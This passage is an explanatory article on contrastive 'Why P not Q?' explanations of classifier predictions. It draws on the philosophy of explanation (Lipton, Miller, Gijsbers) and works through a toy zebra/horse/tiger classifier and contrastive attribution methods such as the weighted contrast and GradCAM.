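# Contrastive and partial explanations of classifier predictions: answering "Why P not Q?"

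## What does "Why P not Q?" ask about a classifier's prediction?

A contrastive explanation of a classifier's prediction answers why the classifier put an input in one class, P, rather than another specific class, Q. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable, took the idea from philosophy and psychology. The practice predates the current wave of interest. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, points out that MYCIN, an early expert system (a program built to reproduce a specialist's reasoning), let its users ask "Why didn't you do X?", where X is the Q.

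A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a loan application or an email, to one of a fixed list of classes. It uses features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, the applicant's income or whether a certain word occurs, to compute one number for each class. This number is called the class score, or "logit", and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

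### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Suppose a classifier labels an animal as a zebra, horse or tiger based on three features, which are stripes, hooves and mane. Each feature is 1 if the animal has it and 0 if it doesn't. Each class has a weight for each feature, plus a constant that is the same for every animal. A class's score is its constant plus the weights of the features the animal has. The animal in this example has all three features.

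| Class | Stripes | Hooves | Mane | Constant | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.947 |
| Horse | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.047 |
| Tiger | 3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.006 |

So the zebra score is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6, the horse score is −1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 3, and the tiger score is 3 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 1. Zebra wins. (The example is an invention. Nobody trained this model on anything, and the weights are small whole numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. They do make rough zoological sense: stripes count for zebra and tiger and against horse.)

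The last column comes from the softmax function, the usual way of turning scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probability of class $k$ with score $s_k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Here the three powers are about 403.4, 20.1 and 2.7, which add up to about 426.2, so the probability of zebra is 403.4/426.2, or about 0.947. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the class with the highest score always gets the highest probability.

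The margin of one class over another is the first class's score minus the second's. Zebra has a margin of 3 over horse and of 5 over tiger. A class is the model's prediction exactly when its margin over every other class is positive.

### The fact and the foil

The fact, P, is the class the model predicted. The foil, Q, is a class the model did not predict, which the questioner contrasts with P. Both terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another, brought them into wide use in explainable AI. For the striped animal, the fact is zebra, and the foil may be horse or tiger, because the questioner chooses it.

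In ordinary conversation, people often leave Q unstated. *Explanation's Many Contrasts*, a chapter on the philosophy of explanation, lists several things the question of why Adam ate the apple could mean: why he ate it and didn't throw it away, why he ate the apple and not another fruit, or why Adam, and not Satan, ate it. "Because he was hungry" may answer the first question but certainly not the second. Which alternatives are relevant depends on the context and on the questioner's interests, a point *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) adopts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

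With people and apples, the list of possible foils has no obvious end. A classifier's list of classes is short and explicit, and for the animal above there are just two candidates. But a person can still ask about a class that isn't on the list. In an imaginary dialogue in Miller's review, a person asks a program that sorts spiders, beetles, bees and flies why it did not label an image as an octopus. The only honest reply is that the program classifies only arthropods. It has no octopus score, so there is no margin to report, and the answer concerns the system's purpose rather than the image.

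### Four kinds of why-question

The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber divided explanatory questions into four types. They work on explanation in the social sciences, and Weber and Van Bouwel (2002), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 3*, used the scheme to argue against the view that the best explanation of a social fact is always a mechanism at the level of individuals. The types carry over to classifiers without much trouble:

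- Plain fact: why does object *a* have property P? (Why did the classifier put this animal in the class zebra?)
- P-contrast: why does object *a* have property P rather than property Q? (Why did it put this animal in the class zebra and not in the class horse?)
- O-contrast: why does object *a* have property P, while object *b* has property Q? (Why did it put this animal in the class zebra, but the one in the next photograph in the class horse?)
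- T-contrast: why does object *a* have property P at one time and property Q at another? (Why did it put this animal in the class zebra today, when last month it put the same animal in the class horse?)

An O-contrast compares two predictions that both happened. If the same model made them, the explanation must lie in a difference between the two inputs. A T-contrast also compares two actual predictions. A fixed classifier of this kind always gives the same output for the same features, so the explanation is either that the features changed (for example, the mane doesn't show in a photograph taken from behind) or that somebody changed the model.

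Unlike O- and T-contrasts, a P-contrast compares the actual output with one that never happened, since the classifier did not call this animal a horse. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller calls P-contrasts "alternative" questions, in which the foil is hypothetical, and O- and T-contrasts "congruent" questions, in which both cases are real. Someone who asks an alternative question usually expected a different output, while someone who asks a congruent question has noticed two outputs that don't seem to fit together.

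Most authors in Miller's review hold that every why-question has a foil, spoken or not. Van Bouwel and Weber think people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, because they want to know how it fits into the world, and that the right answer is then an unbroken causal chain leading up to the fact. Weber and Van Bouwel (2009), in *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts*, give the example of John, who has stolen a bike. One can ask why he stole a bike rather than something else, why he stole something rather than nothing, or simply why he stole a bike. The dispute can stay open here, because a person who says "and not horse" has made the contrast explicit.

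The 2009 paper also distinguishes two motives for asking a contrastive question, which call for different kinds of answer. Sometimes P is a surprise. Only 61% of working-age Belgians had a job in 2006, and someone who expected the European average of 64.4% will want to know which causal factor they overlooked. At other times Q is an ideal. Someone who wants Belgium to reach the European Union's target of 70% is looking for a cause that people can do something about. With a classifier, a loan officer who expected an approval and a rejected applicant who wanted one may both ask "Why rejected, not approved?" If the decisive feature was the applicant's age, saying so gives the officer a satisfactory answer but gives the applicant a true one of no practical use.

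The P-contrast is useful for explaining a single prediction because it requires only one input and one output, with no second animal for comparison and no earlier version of the model. It also requires less speculation about a classifier than about history or daily life. We can only guess what would have led Adam to pick a different fruit, but a classifier of the kind described above has already computed a score for horse alongside the score for zebra. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue similarly that the model and its available features limit the alternatives, and that because the model stays the same while one examines it, a program can work out reliable answers to contrastive questions about it.

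### Full and partial explanations

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis argued that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. That history is enormous and may be infinite, so an explanation only ever gives part of it.

A full explanation accounts for everything that made a difference to the outcome. For most events this is an unreachable ideal, but a prediction has a finite full explanation if we take the model as given and ask only what happened between input and output. That explanation is the model's complete computation on the input. For the striped animal, it consists of nine weights, three constants, three feature values, three sums and the softmax step, all shown in the table above. A complete record is still possible in principle for larger models, but Mittelstadt and colleagues describe systems whose internal state consists of millions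 of interdependent values, and they doubt that a person could fully understand how such a system reaches its decisions.

Taking the model as given leaves out two reasonable questions from the arthropod dialogue. The person asks how the program came to associate eight legs with spiders, which is a question about how the model got its weights, and the reply refers to the examples in its training data. The person also asks why the program counted eight legs in the image and not six, which is a question about where the feature values came from. The computation that leads from feature values to a class explains neither the weights nor the feature values.

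A partial explanation is a true but incomplete part of the full one. For example, "The animal has stripes, and stripes add 3 to the zebra score" is true but leaves out hooves, mane and everything about the other two classes. Partial explanations differ from approximations. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe much of the work in explainable AI as building a simple model that imitates a complicated one and offering the simple model as the explanation. They compare this with Newtonian physics, which is useful to engineers over a wide range of conditions but inaccurate outside it. Unlike a partial explanation, an approximation can be wrong about the prediction that someone is asking about. A listener may still draw a false conclusion from a partial explanation.

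A contrastive explanation is a partial explanation that cites only what made the difference between P and Q. This rule for what to include derives from Lipton's account of contrast.

### One prediction or the whole model

People use "explaining the model" to mean either describing how the model behaves across all possible inputs or saying why it gave a particular output for a particular input. Three yes/no features (stripes, hooves and mane) allow eight possible animals. "Stripes add 3 to the zebra score" is true of every striped animal. "This animal was classified as a zebra rather than a horse because of its stripes" explains the result for only one of the eight, and does not imply that all striped animals are classified as zebras. An animal with stripes but no hooves or mane scores 3 for zebra, 0 for horse and 4 for tiger, so the model classifies it as a tiger.

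"Why P not Q?" asks about a single decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that explaining a single decision gives no evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy, and this applies equally to contrastive explanations.

### The question and one way of answering it

The literature often conflates contrastive and counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual input is a changed version of the input that the model classifies differently. Removing only the animal's stripes changes the scores to 3 for zebra, 4 for horse and −2 for tiger, so the model now predicts horse. The stripeless animal is therefore a counterfactual input, and showing it is a good way to answer "Why zebra, not horse?"

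But the foil is an output, the class that the model might have given, whereas a counterfactual input is a changed input that would produce that class. One foil can have many counterfactual inputs. Three of the eight possible animals, for example, are classified as horses. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction, in which a contrastive explanation gives the reason why the fact occurred and the foil did not, and a counterfactual explanation identifies which past events would have brought the foil about. Some authors blur this distinction by calling Q itself "the counterfactual", which is why Miller's review keeps the word "foil" for the outcome that someone expected and "counterfactual" for the imagined case in which a cause is missing. Searching for a changed input is one way to answer "Why P not Q?" Another is to compare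 the two class scores directly, which doesn't require a changed input.

The zebra example is small enough for anyone to read the full and contrastive explanations side by side, and comparing them raises three questions. How much of the computation can the answer leave out once somebody adds "and not horse"? Why would a person prefer the shorter answer when the complete one contains everything in it? And what would someone who has heard only the shorter answer still not know, or wrongly believe, about the prediction?

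## How does naming Q reduce what an explanation has to mention?

Naming Q lets an explanation leave out whatever P and Q have in common. Philosophers came to this idea by noticing that why-questions can be ambiguous. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly answered that banks are where the money is. The priest presumably wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of leading an honest life, but Sutton explained why he robbed them instead of, say, grocery shops. Alan Garfinkel used the story in 1981 to argue that a why-question has no definite meaning until somebody supplies the alternatives. Bas van Fraassen had drawn much the same conclusion a year earlier from the question of why Adam ate the apple.

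Contrastivism is the view that all explanations answer a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" Khalifa, a self-described contrastivist, points out that the question of why Jane rather than John did well in chemistry needs a very different answer from the question of why Jane did well in chemistry rather than in biology.

Opponents can argue that Sutton did explain why he robbed banks, and that the priest merely wanted to hear more. Or they can argue that the plain question has one complete answer, which combines the answers to all the contrastive questions, and that Sutton gave only part of it. An example from Lipton, about an evening at the theatre, challenges the first argument.

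### Lipton's difference condition

Explaining why P rather than Q can be easier than explaining why P. Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on an evening when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he went to *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went out at all.

His rule for answering such questions is the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, one cites a cause of P and, in the wording Miller quotes, "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q". The history of not-Q is whatever actually led to Q not happening.

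In *Making a Difference*, Lipton defends the rule against a rival from Lewis, who thought the explanation should be a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. In 1979 Lewis went to Monash University, in Melbourne, rather than to Oxford. The invitation from Monash passes Lewis's test, but his wish to be among good friends fails it, because he had good friends in Oxford too. If Oxford had also invited him, the Monash invitation would still pass, since it could hardly have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain the choice. Lipton's rule handles this case correctly because it requires the corresponding event, here an invitation from Oxford, to be absent.

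A well-chosen foil holds part of the past fixed, so the explanation doesn't have to mention anything the two cases share, including similarities the questioner doesn't know about. Lipton adds that this gives "sufficiency on the cheap". A single cause hardly ever guarantees its effect, but when the shared conditions are held fixed, the cause that made the difference may nearly guarantee P rather than Q.

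He acknowledges that the condition leaves three problems open. First, it lacks a principled account of which events correspond. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, for example, but that absence is irrelevant. Second, there may be only one case to examine. When the mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls, there is no second thermometer in which to look for a missing rise in temperature. Third, several causes may differ at once, some favouring P and others Q. The last two problems also affect questions about a classifier's prediction, because such a question concerns a single input and because P and Q usually differ in many ways. The second problem is milder for a classifier, though, because the model also computes a score for Q, which gives us two actual calculations to compare.

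### Is "P rather than Q" just "P and not Q"?

Dennis Temple and John Carroll thought contrasts needed no special theory. In their view, explaining why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away means explaining both why he ate it and why he didn't throw it away. David-Hillel Ruben analysed the contrast as P happening and thereby preventing Q. On both analyses, a contrastive explanation contains an explanation of P, so naming Q could never reduce what the explanation has to mention.

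Carroll replied to the theatre example that Lipton's preference for contemporary plays does explain why he went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, objects that a preference is only a ranking. Someone who hates contemporary plays but hates older ones even more still prefers the contemporary ones. This preference explains the choice between the two theatres, but it would be a bizarre explanation of why this person spent the evening watching *Jumpers*.

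The same is true of a classifier. In Miller's example of the program that sorts arthropods, he supposes we know only that the animal in an image has four wings. That is enough to explain why the program labelled it a bee rather than a fly, because a fly has two wings, but it doesn't give the full cause of the label "bee", which also depends on legs, eyes and a stinger.

Hitchcock's *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism* (1999) keeps P at the centre and still gets the shorter answer. The paper is mainly about chance events. It argues, against some philosophers, that anyone who accepts explanations of why such an event occurred must also accept explanations of why it occurred rather than some other. On Hitchcock's account, a factor is relevant to P if it changes the probability of P given the background information. To explain why P rather than Q, we add "P or Q" to that background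 and explain P. Lipton's preference is then enough, because we take for granted that he went to one of the two plays.

Gijsbers calls this a licence, because whoever asks the contrastive question allows the explainer to use "P or Q" without explaining it. Temple and Carroll could add the licence to their theory, but that would undo the theory, because once "P or Q" is given, explaining P already explains not-Q. This leaves one explanation instead of the two they promised.

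Lipton also believed that a contrast is sometimes harder to explain than the plain fact. Being in the mood for a philosophical play might explain why he went to *Jumpers*, but not why he chose it over *Candide*, which is philosophical too. Gijsbers replies that if another philosophical play was on, the mood doesn't explain the plain fact either. That seems right, and it means that a foil which excludes P can make the job easier or leave it as it was, but can't make it harder. Gijsbers gives a rule for comparing two questions: "Why P rather than Q?" is at least as easy as "Why P′ rather than Q′?" exactly when

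$$P' \rightarrow P \quad\text{and}\quad Q \rightarrow Q'.$$

Making the fact less specific or the foil more specific can make a contrastive question easier to answer, and never makes it harder. For example, "Why zebra, not horse?" is at least as easy as "Why zebra, not something else?", because being a horse implies being something other than a zebra. This rule can't be used to compare horse and tiger as foils, because neither implies the other.

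### Contrastive answers as fragments of a full one

Gijsbers sided with the contrastivists in 2011 but later concluded that the two camps disagree only about a word.

Non-contrastivists have to admit, given the theatre example, that a contrast can be easier to explain than P alone. They can still keep most of their view by saying that a contrastive explanation is part of a larger explanation of P. It cites only those factors that made a difference to P and also separate P from Q.

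Someone can ask for the larger explanation by refusing to name a contrast. Suppose a person sees a green flame, asks why there is a green flame here, and rejects every contrast offered, such as green rather than blue or a flame rather than none. A contrastivist can still rephrase the question as "Why P rather than not-P?", but this restricts nothing. It lets the explainer assume only "P or not-P", a truth of logic that every explainer may use anyway. So the question makes sense, but it is a request for every factor without which there might have been no green flame here.

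Railton (1981), in *Probability, explanation, and information*, called the answer to such a request the ideal explanatory text, which would give an event's whole history and the laws behind it. Lewis lists an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car as causes of one crash, and each of these has its own history, so nobody could write out the whole text.

Citing only the immediate causes doesn't help. Suppose you see a colleague fall past your third-floor window, and somebody explains that a second earlier he was falling past the fifth floor, with gravity pulling him down and nothing in the way. Those causes were sufficient, but you are as puzzled as before, because you wanted to know why he was falling rather than safely inside.

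The contrastive question has no complete answer either. One answer is that he jumped from the roof. Another is that he had never sought help, because he distrusted doctors, because a surgeon had once amputated the wrong leg. Another is that there are no benevolent angels, so none caught him. The list can continue for as long as the listener is curious. In practice, people answer both kinds of question partially, so both camps have to count partial answers as answers or else say that nobody ever explains anything. The remaining disagreement is over whether to reserve the word "explanation" for complete answers or for partial ones.

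The view that a contrastive explanation is a fragment of a whole explanation is persuasive to anyone who thinks an explanation is a collection of factors that make a difference to the outcome, which can be divided and recombined. Philosophers who think explaining is something else, such as fitting an event into a unified picture of the world, have less reason to accept it. The view suits classifiers unusually well, because the whole explanation is finite and a contrastive question about it can have a complete answer.

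### What drops out for the striped animal

Subtracting another class's weights from zebra's, feature by feature, shows which fragment separates zebra from that class. Because the animal has all three features, the differences in each row add up to zebra's margin over that class.

| | Stripes | Hooves | Mane | Constant | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra minus horse | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
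| Zebra minus tiger | 0 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 5 |

Hooves add 2 to both the zebra score and the horse score, so they have a counterpart on the other side and cancel, as Lipton's condition requires. The mane cancels in the same way. Only stripes remain, along with a constant of −1 that slightly favors horse. Against tiger, the stripes cancel, and hooves and mane distinguish zebra from tiger.

Stripes have the same role here as the preference for contemporary plays in Lipton's example. They explain why the model chose zebra rather than horse, but not why it chose zebra, since it classifies an animal with stripes and no other features as a tiger. Explaining the choice of zebra over horse doesn't require mentioning hooves or mane, because whether or not an animal has them, it scores 3 points higher for zebra than for horse if it has stripes and 1 point lower if it doesn't.

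A person who insists on "Why zebra, rather than not zebra?" needs both rows, and with them all three features.

### Softmax with two classes

The saving also shows up in the probabilities. Suppose we take for granted that the answer is P or Q, and work out the probability of P on that assumption. The softmax total over all the classes then cancels:

$$\frac{p_P}{p_P+p_Q}=\frac{e^{s_P}}{e^{s_P}+e^{s_Q}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_P-s_Q)}}.$$

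The last step divides the top and bottom by $e^{s_P}$, which leaves only the margin $s_P - s_Q$. The margin is 3 for zebra against horse, which gives a probability of 0.953, and 5 for zebra against tiger, which gives 0.993. No other class's score affects either probability.

The next table shows how the probability of zebra changes when the animal loses one feature.

| Feature removed | All three classes | Zebra or horse only | Zebra or tiger only |
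|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.947 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Stripes | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.993 |
| Hooves | 0.705 | 0.953 | 0.731 |
| Mane | 0.909 | 0.953 | 0.953 |

Every feature matters when all three classes are considered, but hooves and mane stop mattering when the only classes are zebra and horse. This closely resembles Hitchcock's test, which adds "P or Q" to the background and asks which factors still change the probability of P. Hitchcock was writing about chance in the world, whereas softmax probabilities are numbers computed by a deterministic program. But the arithmetic is the same, because restricting softmax to two classes is equivalent to conditioning on "P or Q".

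One can also put the fragments back together. If $m_Q$ is the margin of P over Q, the full probability is

$$p_P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{Q\neq P}e^{-m_Q}},$$

which for the striped animal is $1/(1+e^{-3}+e^{-5})$, or 0.947 again. So all the contrasts together restore the model's probability, much as Gijsbers would have it. They don't restore the scores themselves. If someone added 10 to all three constants, every margin and every probability would stay the same. The complete computation contains that detail, but it makes no difference to the prediction.

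### Miller's definition

Subtraction works because this classifier adds up weights. Miller gives a more general definition that requires only a structural causal model. Such a model consists of a list of variables and, for each dependent variable, a function that determines its value from the others. For the striped animal, the variables are the three features and the output. The model is $M$, and $u$ is the outside conditions that determine the input. The fact $\varphi$ is that the output is zebra, and the foil $\psi$ is that the output is horse.

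The definition builds on an existing one by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Variables $X$ having the values $x$ are an actual cause of $\varphi$ if (1) both $X=x$ and $\varphi$ are true, (2) giving $X$ some other values, possibly while holding certain other variables at their actual values, would make $\varphi$ false, and (3) no smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions. A partial cause is any part of an actual cause. Having stripes is an actual cause of the zebra label, because removing them changes the label to horse. Hooves and mane are an actual cause only jointly, since the label stays zebra if one of them is removed and changes to tiger if both are.

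A contrastive cause is a pair, $\langle X=x,\;X=y\rangle$, that meets five conditions:

1. $X=x$ is a partial cause of $\varphi$ in the actual situation.
2. $\psi$ is false in the actual situation.
3. In some hypothetical situation, which we reach by setting certain variables to new values, $X=y$ is a partial cause of $\psi$.
4. $(X=x)\cap(X=y)=\emptyset$, so no variable has the same value on both sides.
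5. $X$ is as large as it can be without breaking the other conditions.

The fourth is Lipton's difference condition. In Miller's arthropod example, explaining why an animal is a bee rather than a fly takes two pairs: a stinger rather than no stinger, and four wings rather than two. Both animals have six legs and five compound eyes, so those features drop out. Shared features also drop out in the zebra example. For zebra rather than horse, the definition gives stripes rather than no stripes. For zebra rather than tiger, it gives separate pairs for hooves and the mane, because adding either to an animal with only stripes is enough to change its classification from tiger to zebra.

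The third condition is that Q must be possible. If no input could make the model output Q, there is no difference to cite. The arthropod program, for example, could not output "octopus" because it had no class for it.

Miller also states a theorem that connects the definition with presupposition. Under this theorem, if the model is restricted so that exactly one of $\varphi$ and $\psi$ is always true, written $\varphi\oplus\psi$, an ordinary actual cause of $\varphi$ in the restricted model involves the same variables as a contrastive cause in the original one. If every animal had to be a zebra or a horse, stripes would be the only feature that could change the label.

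There is an independent argument for stating a cause as a pair. Gijsbers holds that a complete explanatory sentence has the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D", and uses this to explain why adding a true detail can spoil an explanation. "This salt dissolved because it was salt under a dissolving spell" is a bad explanation because it suggests that salt without the spell would have behaved differently. "Zebra rather than horse, because it has stripes and a mane" has the same flaw. The animal has a mane, which adds 1 to the zebra score, but losing it would not have narrowed zebra's lead over horse.

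In Miller's account, a contrastive cause becomes a contrastive explanation only relative to what the listener knows. The listener must already accept that $\varphi$ is true and $\psi$ is not, must be unsure whether the cited pair holds, and should hear nothing superfluous. The listener's knowledge therefore shortens the explanation further, after the foil has already shortened it. If someone can already see the stripes in the photograph, there are no features left to tell them about. Miller handles such cases by letting an explanation include a formula about the model itself, since this viewer may not know that the model counts stripes as evidence for zebra and against horse.

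Miller concedes that it is hard to argue that any definition of contrastive cause is the correct one, and instead argues that the proposed definition is consistent with accepted principles. The definition also assumes that the explainer knows the model completely.

### When the foil saves nothing

The more features P and Q share, the more an explanation can leave out when Q is named as the foil. Miller's arthropods differ in up to five features: the number of legs, eyes, and wings, whether the eyes are compound, and whether there is a stinger. A beetle and a fly differ only in the number of eyes, so an answer to "Why beetle, not fly?" can leave out the other four features. A bee and a fly differ in two. A spider and a bee differ in all five, so an answer to "Why spider, not bee?" can't leave out any.

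The same can happen with weights. Suppose the zebra classifier had a fourth class, duck, with weights of −2 for stripes, −3 for hooves and −1 for a mane. Subtracting duck's weights from zebra's gives 5, 5 and 2. Nothing cancels, and every number is larger than in the zebra score alone. Naming duck as the foil still removes the scores for horse and tiger, and would remove 998 scores in a model with a thousand classes, but the explanation has to mention just as many features.

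The subtraction table has exact zeros because its weights were chosen to produce them. Training adjusts weights in small steps, so two classes will seldom end up with exactly the same weight for a feature. Zebra minus horse might be 3.9 for stripes, 0.2 for hooves and −0.1 for mane. Applied strictly, the difference condition would include all three features in the answer, so someone has to decide how small a difference is too small to mention.

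## How can the answer be read from the difference between two class scores?

An attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to some output of the model. Methods that answer "Why P?" usually divide the score of P among the features. To answer "Why P not Q?", one divides up the margin of P over Q instead. In a classifier that adds up weights, feature $i$, with value $x_i$, contributes

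$$(w_{P,i}-w_{Q,i})\,x_i$$

to the margin, where $w_{P,i}$ and $w_{Q,i}$ are its weights for the two classes. For the striped animal, with horse as the foil, stripes contribute 4, and hooves and mane contribute nothing. A neural network has no weights that connect its inputs directly to its classes, so most of the work lies in finding a substitute for them.

### Why the score of P isn't enough

The score of P can mislead even in a linear model. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) points out that a feature's attribution can change without any change in the classifier's behavior. Suppose we add 10 to the weight for stripes in all three classes. Every prediction and probability stays the same, just as it would if we added 10 to all three constants. But the contribution of stripes to the zebra score rises from 3 to 13, while their contribution to the margin over horse is still 4.

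The same problem occurs in photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes a class score backwards through a network, dividing it at each layer among the units that produced it, until every pixel has a share. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied this method to a picture containing a zebra and an African elephant. The heat maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" came out the same, with both animals highlighted in each. A contrastive version of the method, which also takes the other classes into account, marked only the zebra's pixels for "zebra". *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) used a network's gradients to answer "Why P, rather than Q?" about images without altering them.

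It isn't obvious that subtraction is the right way to combine an attribution for P with an attribution for Q. One could take a ratio, for example. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, prove that it is the only way that meets three requirements. Their setting is a network of statements that support or attack one another, each with a numerical strength, and one can rewrite a simple neural network in this form. The requirements are:

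- Swapping P and Q reverses the sign of every attribution.
- If a feature has no influence on Q, its contrastive attribution equals its ordinary attribution for P.
- Contrasts add up, so that P over Q equals P over R plus R over Q, for any third class R.

We can see why only subtraction satisfies these by choosing a class R that the feature doesn't influence. If the feature's ordinary attributions are $a$ for P and $b$ for Q, then its attribution is $a$ for P over R and $-b$ for R over Q, and the sum is $a-b$.

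The third requirement also saves work. Hooves contribute 4 to zebra over tiger and −4 to tiger over horse, so they contribute 0 to zebra over horse. Fifty possible diagnoses form 1,225 pairs, but 49 contrasts are enough to work out the rest by addition.

### When the model isn't linear

The weight of a feature is the rate at which a score changes as the feature changes. In a neural network, the gradient supplies this rate. It is a list with one number per input, each giving how fast an output would change if that input changed slightly. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients:

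$$\nabla_x(s_P-s_Q)=\nabla_x s_P-\nabla_x s_Q.$$

In the linear classifier the right-hand side is just the difference in weights, which is the same for every animal. Otherwise it can depend on which animal we ask about. Suppose the zebra score included 2 extra points for animals that have both stripes and hooves. The margin over horse would be

$$4\cdot\text{stripes}+2\cdot\text{stripes}\cdot\text{hooves}-1,$$

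or 5 for the animal with all three features. Hooves no longer cancel completely. They add 2 to the margin if the animal has stripes and nothing if it doesn't.

There is now more than one reasonable way to divide the margin among the features. Gradient × input multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. Erasure removes one feature at a time and records how far the margin falls. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, which here is an animal with no features. It then moves in a straight line to the actual input and accumulates the gradient along the way.

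| Method | Stripes | Hooves | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Erasure | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Removing both features lowers the margin from 5 to −1, a drop of 6. The scores from gradient × input and from erasure add up to more than 6 because both methods count the 2 extra points twice, once for stripes and once for hooves. Integrated gradients and Shapley values split those points evenly between the two features. Shapley values do this by averaging each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features could be added.

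Yin and colleagues suggest choosing the method by purpose: removal to find out what would happen without the feature, gradients to measure sensitivity to small changes, and Shapley values if the numbers should add up to the whole difference. This advice is sensible, but single-feature numbers can't show that the extra points came from a combination of features. Someone who reads "stripes 5, hooves 1" would wrongly expect hooves to add points for an animal without stripes.

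### When nobody names Q

If a person asks only "Why zebra?", a tool that explains the probability of P, and not its score, brings in foils of its own. To see which ones, take the logarithm of the softmax formula:

$$\log p_P=s_P-\log\sum_k e^{s_k}.$$

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the classes' gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can write

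$$\nabla\log p_P=\nabla s_P-\sum_k p_k\nabla s_k=\sum_k p_k(\nabla s_P-\nabla s_k),$$

and because $\nabla p_P=p_P\nabla\log p_P$,

$$\nabla p_P=p_P\sum_k p_k(\nabla s_P-\nabla s_k).$$

So the gradient of P's probability is a weighted sum of the gradients of all its margins, in which each rival counts in proportion to its own probability. (The term for P itself is zero.)

For the striped animal, horse has a probability of 0.0471 and tiger 0.0064. The gradient for stripes is 0.947 × (0.0471 × 4 + 0.0064 × 0), or about 0.178. For hooves it is 0.947 × (0.0471 × 0 + 0.0064 × 4), or about 0.024, and for the mane it is half that, 0.012. Horse accounts for 88% of the probability not assigned to zebra, so the answer to "Why zebra?" mostly explains "Why zebra, not horse?"

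Wang and Wang published this result in a slightly different form. Their "weighted contrast" starts with the attribution for P and subtracts an average of the attributions for the other classes, weighted by a softmax over those classes alone. For gradients, this equals $\nabla p_P$ divided by $p_P(1-p_P)$. The divisor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't affect their order or signs. They compare the weighted contrast with two earlier schemes: the mean contrast, which subtracts a plain average of the other classes, and the max contrast, which subtracts only the runner-up. These are the values for the striped animal:

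| What is divided up | Stripes | Hooves | Mane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra score alone | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean contrast | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Max contrast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted contrast | 3.52 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The mean contrast weights tiger and horse equally, although tiger was never close. The max contrast leaves tiger out. The weighted contrast is a compromise, but as with the max contrast, the foil can change without anybody noticing. If the animal's hooves are removed, the scores become 4 for zebra, 1 for horse and 3 for tiger. The prediction is still zebra, but tiger now has 88% of the remaining probability. The weighted contrast's value for stripes falls from 3.52 to 0.48, and its value for the mane rises from 0.24 to 1.76. Someone who asked "Why zebra?" about both animals would be told about stripes the first time and the mane the second, mainly because the foil had switched from horse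 to tiger.

One foil doesn't always dominate the weighted contrast. If a thousand foils share the remaining probability evenly, the weighted contrast equals the mean contrast, and the answer isn't about any particular foil.

Whether a user gets these hidden foils can depend on whether the model includes the softmax step. Integrated gradients was meant for probabilities, but programmers who build classifiers in PyTorch, a popular software library, usually leave that step out. Wang and Wang note that people therefore often apply the method to scores without mentioning the difference.

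A photograph of a black-footed albatross illustrates the difference. A network misclassified it as a northern fulmar, giving fulmar a probability of 0.731 and albatross 0.221. GradCAM, a widely used heat-map method, highlighted the bird for both classes. Blurring the pixels that GradCAM marked as counting against albatross should have raised the albatross probability, but it fell below 0.05. When the pixels were chosen using the weighted contrast instead, the probability rose to 0.835.

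In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) found the same pattern across many images. They trained a network on bird photographs and selected those for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. On average, that class held 0.288 of the top two classes' combined probability. They then blurred everything except the regions that favored the second class. Its share rose to 0.461 when ordinary GradCAM was used to find those regions and to 0.759 when the weighted contrast was used. The weighted contrast had an advantage because the test measures a relative probability and the method is built from one. They also found an erroneous equation in the original paper and couldn't get their heat maps to look like the published ones.

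### Projecting away what P and Q share

In most neural classifiers the last step is linear. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the hidden representation $h$, and each class score is a weighted sum of those numbers. If $w_P$ and $w_Q$ are the two lists of weights, the margin is $u\cdot h$, where $u=w_P-w_Q$. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, keep only the part of $h$ that lies along $u$:

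$$h'=\frac{u\cdot h}{u\cdot u}\,u.$$

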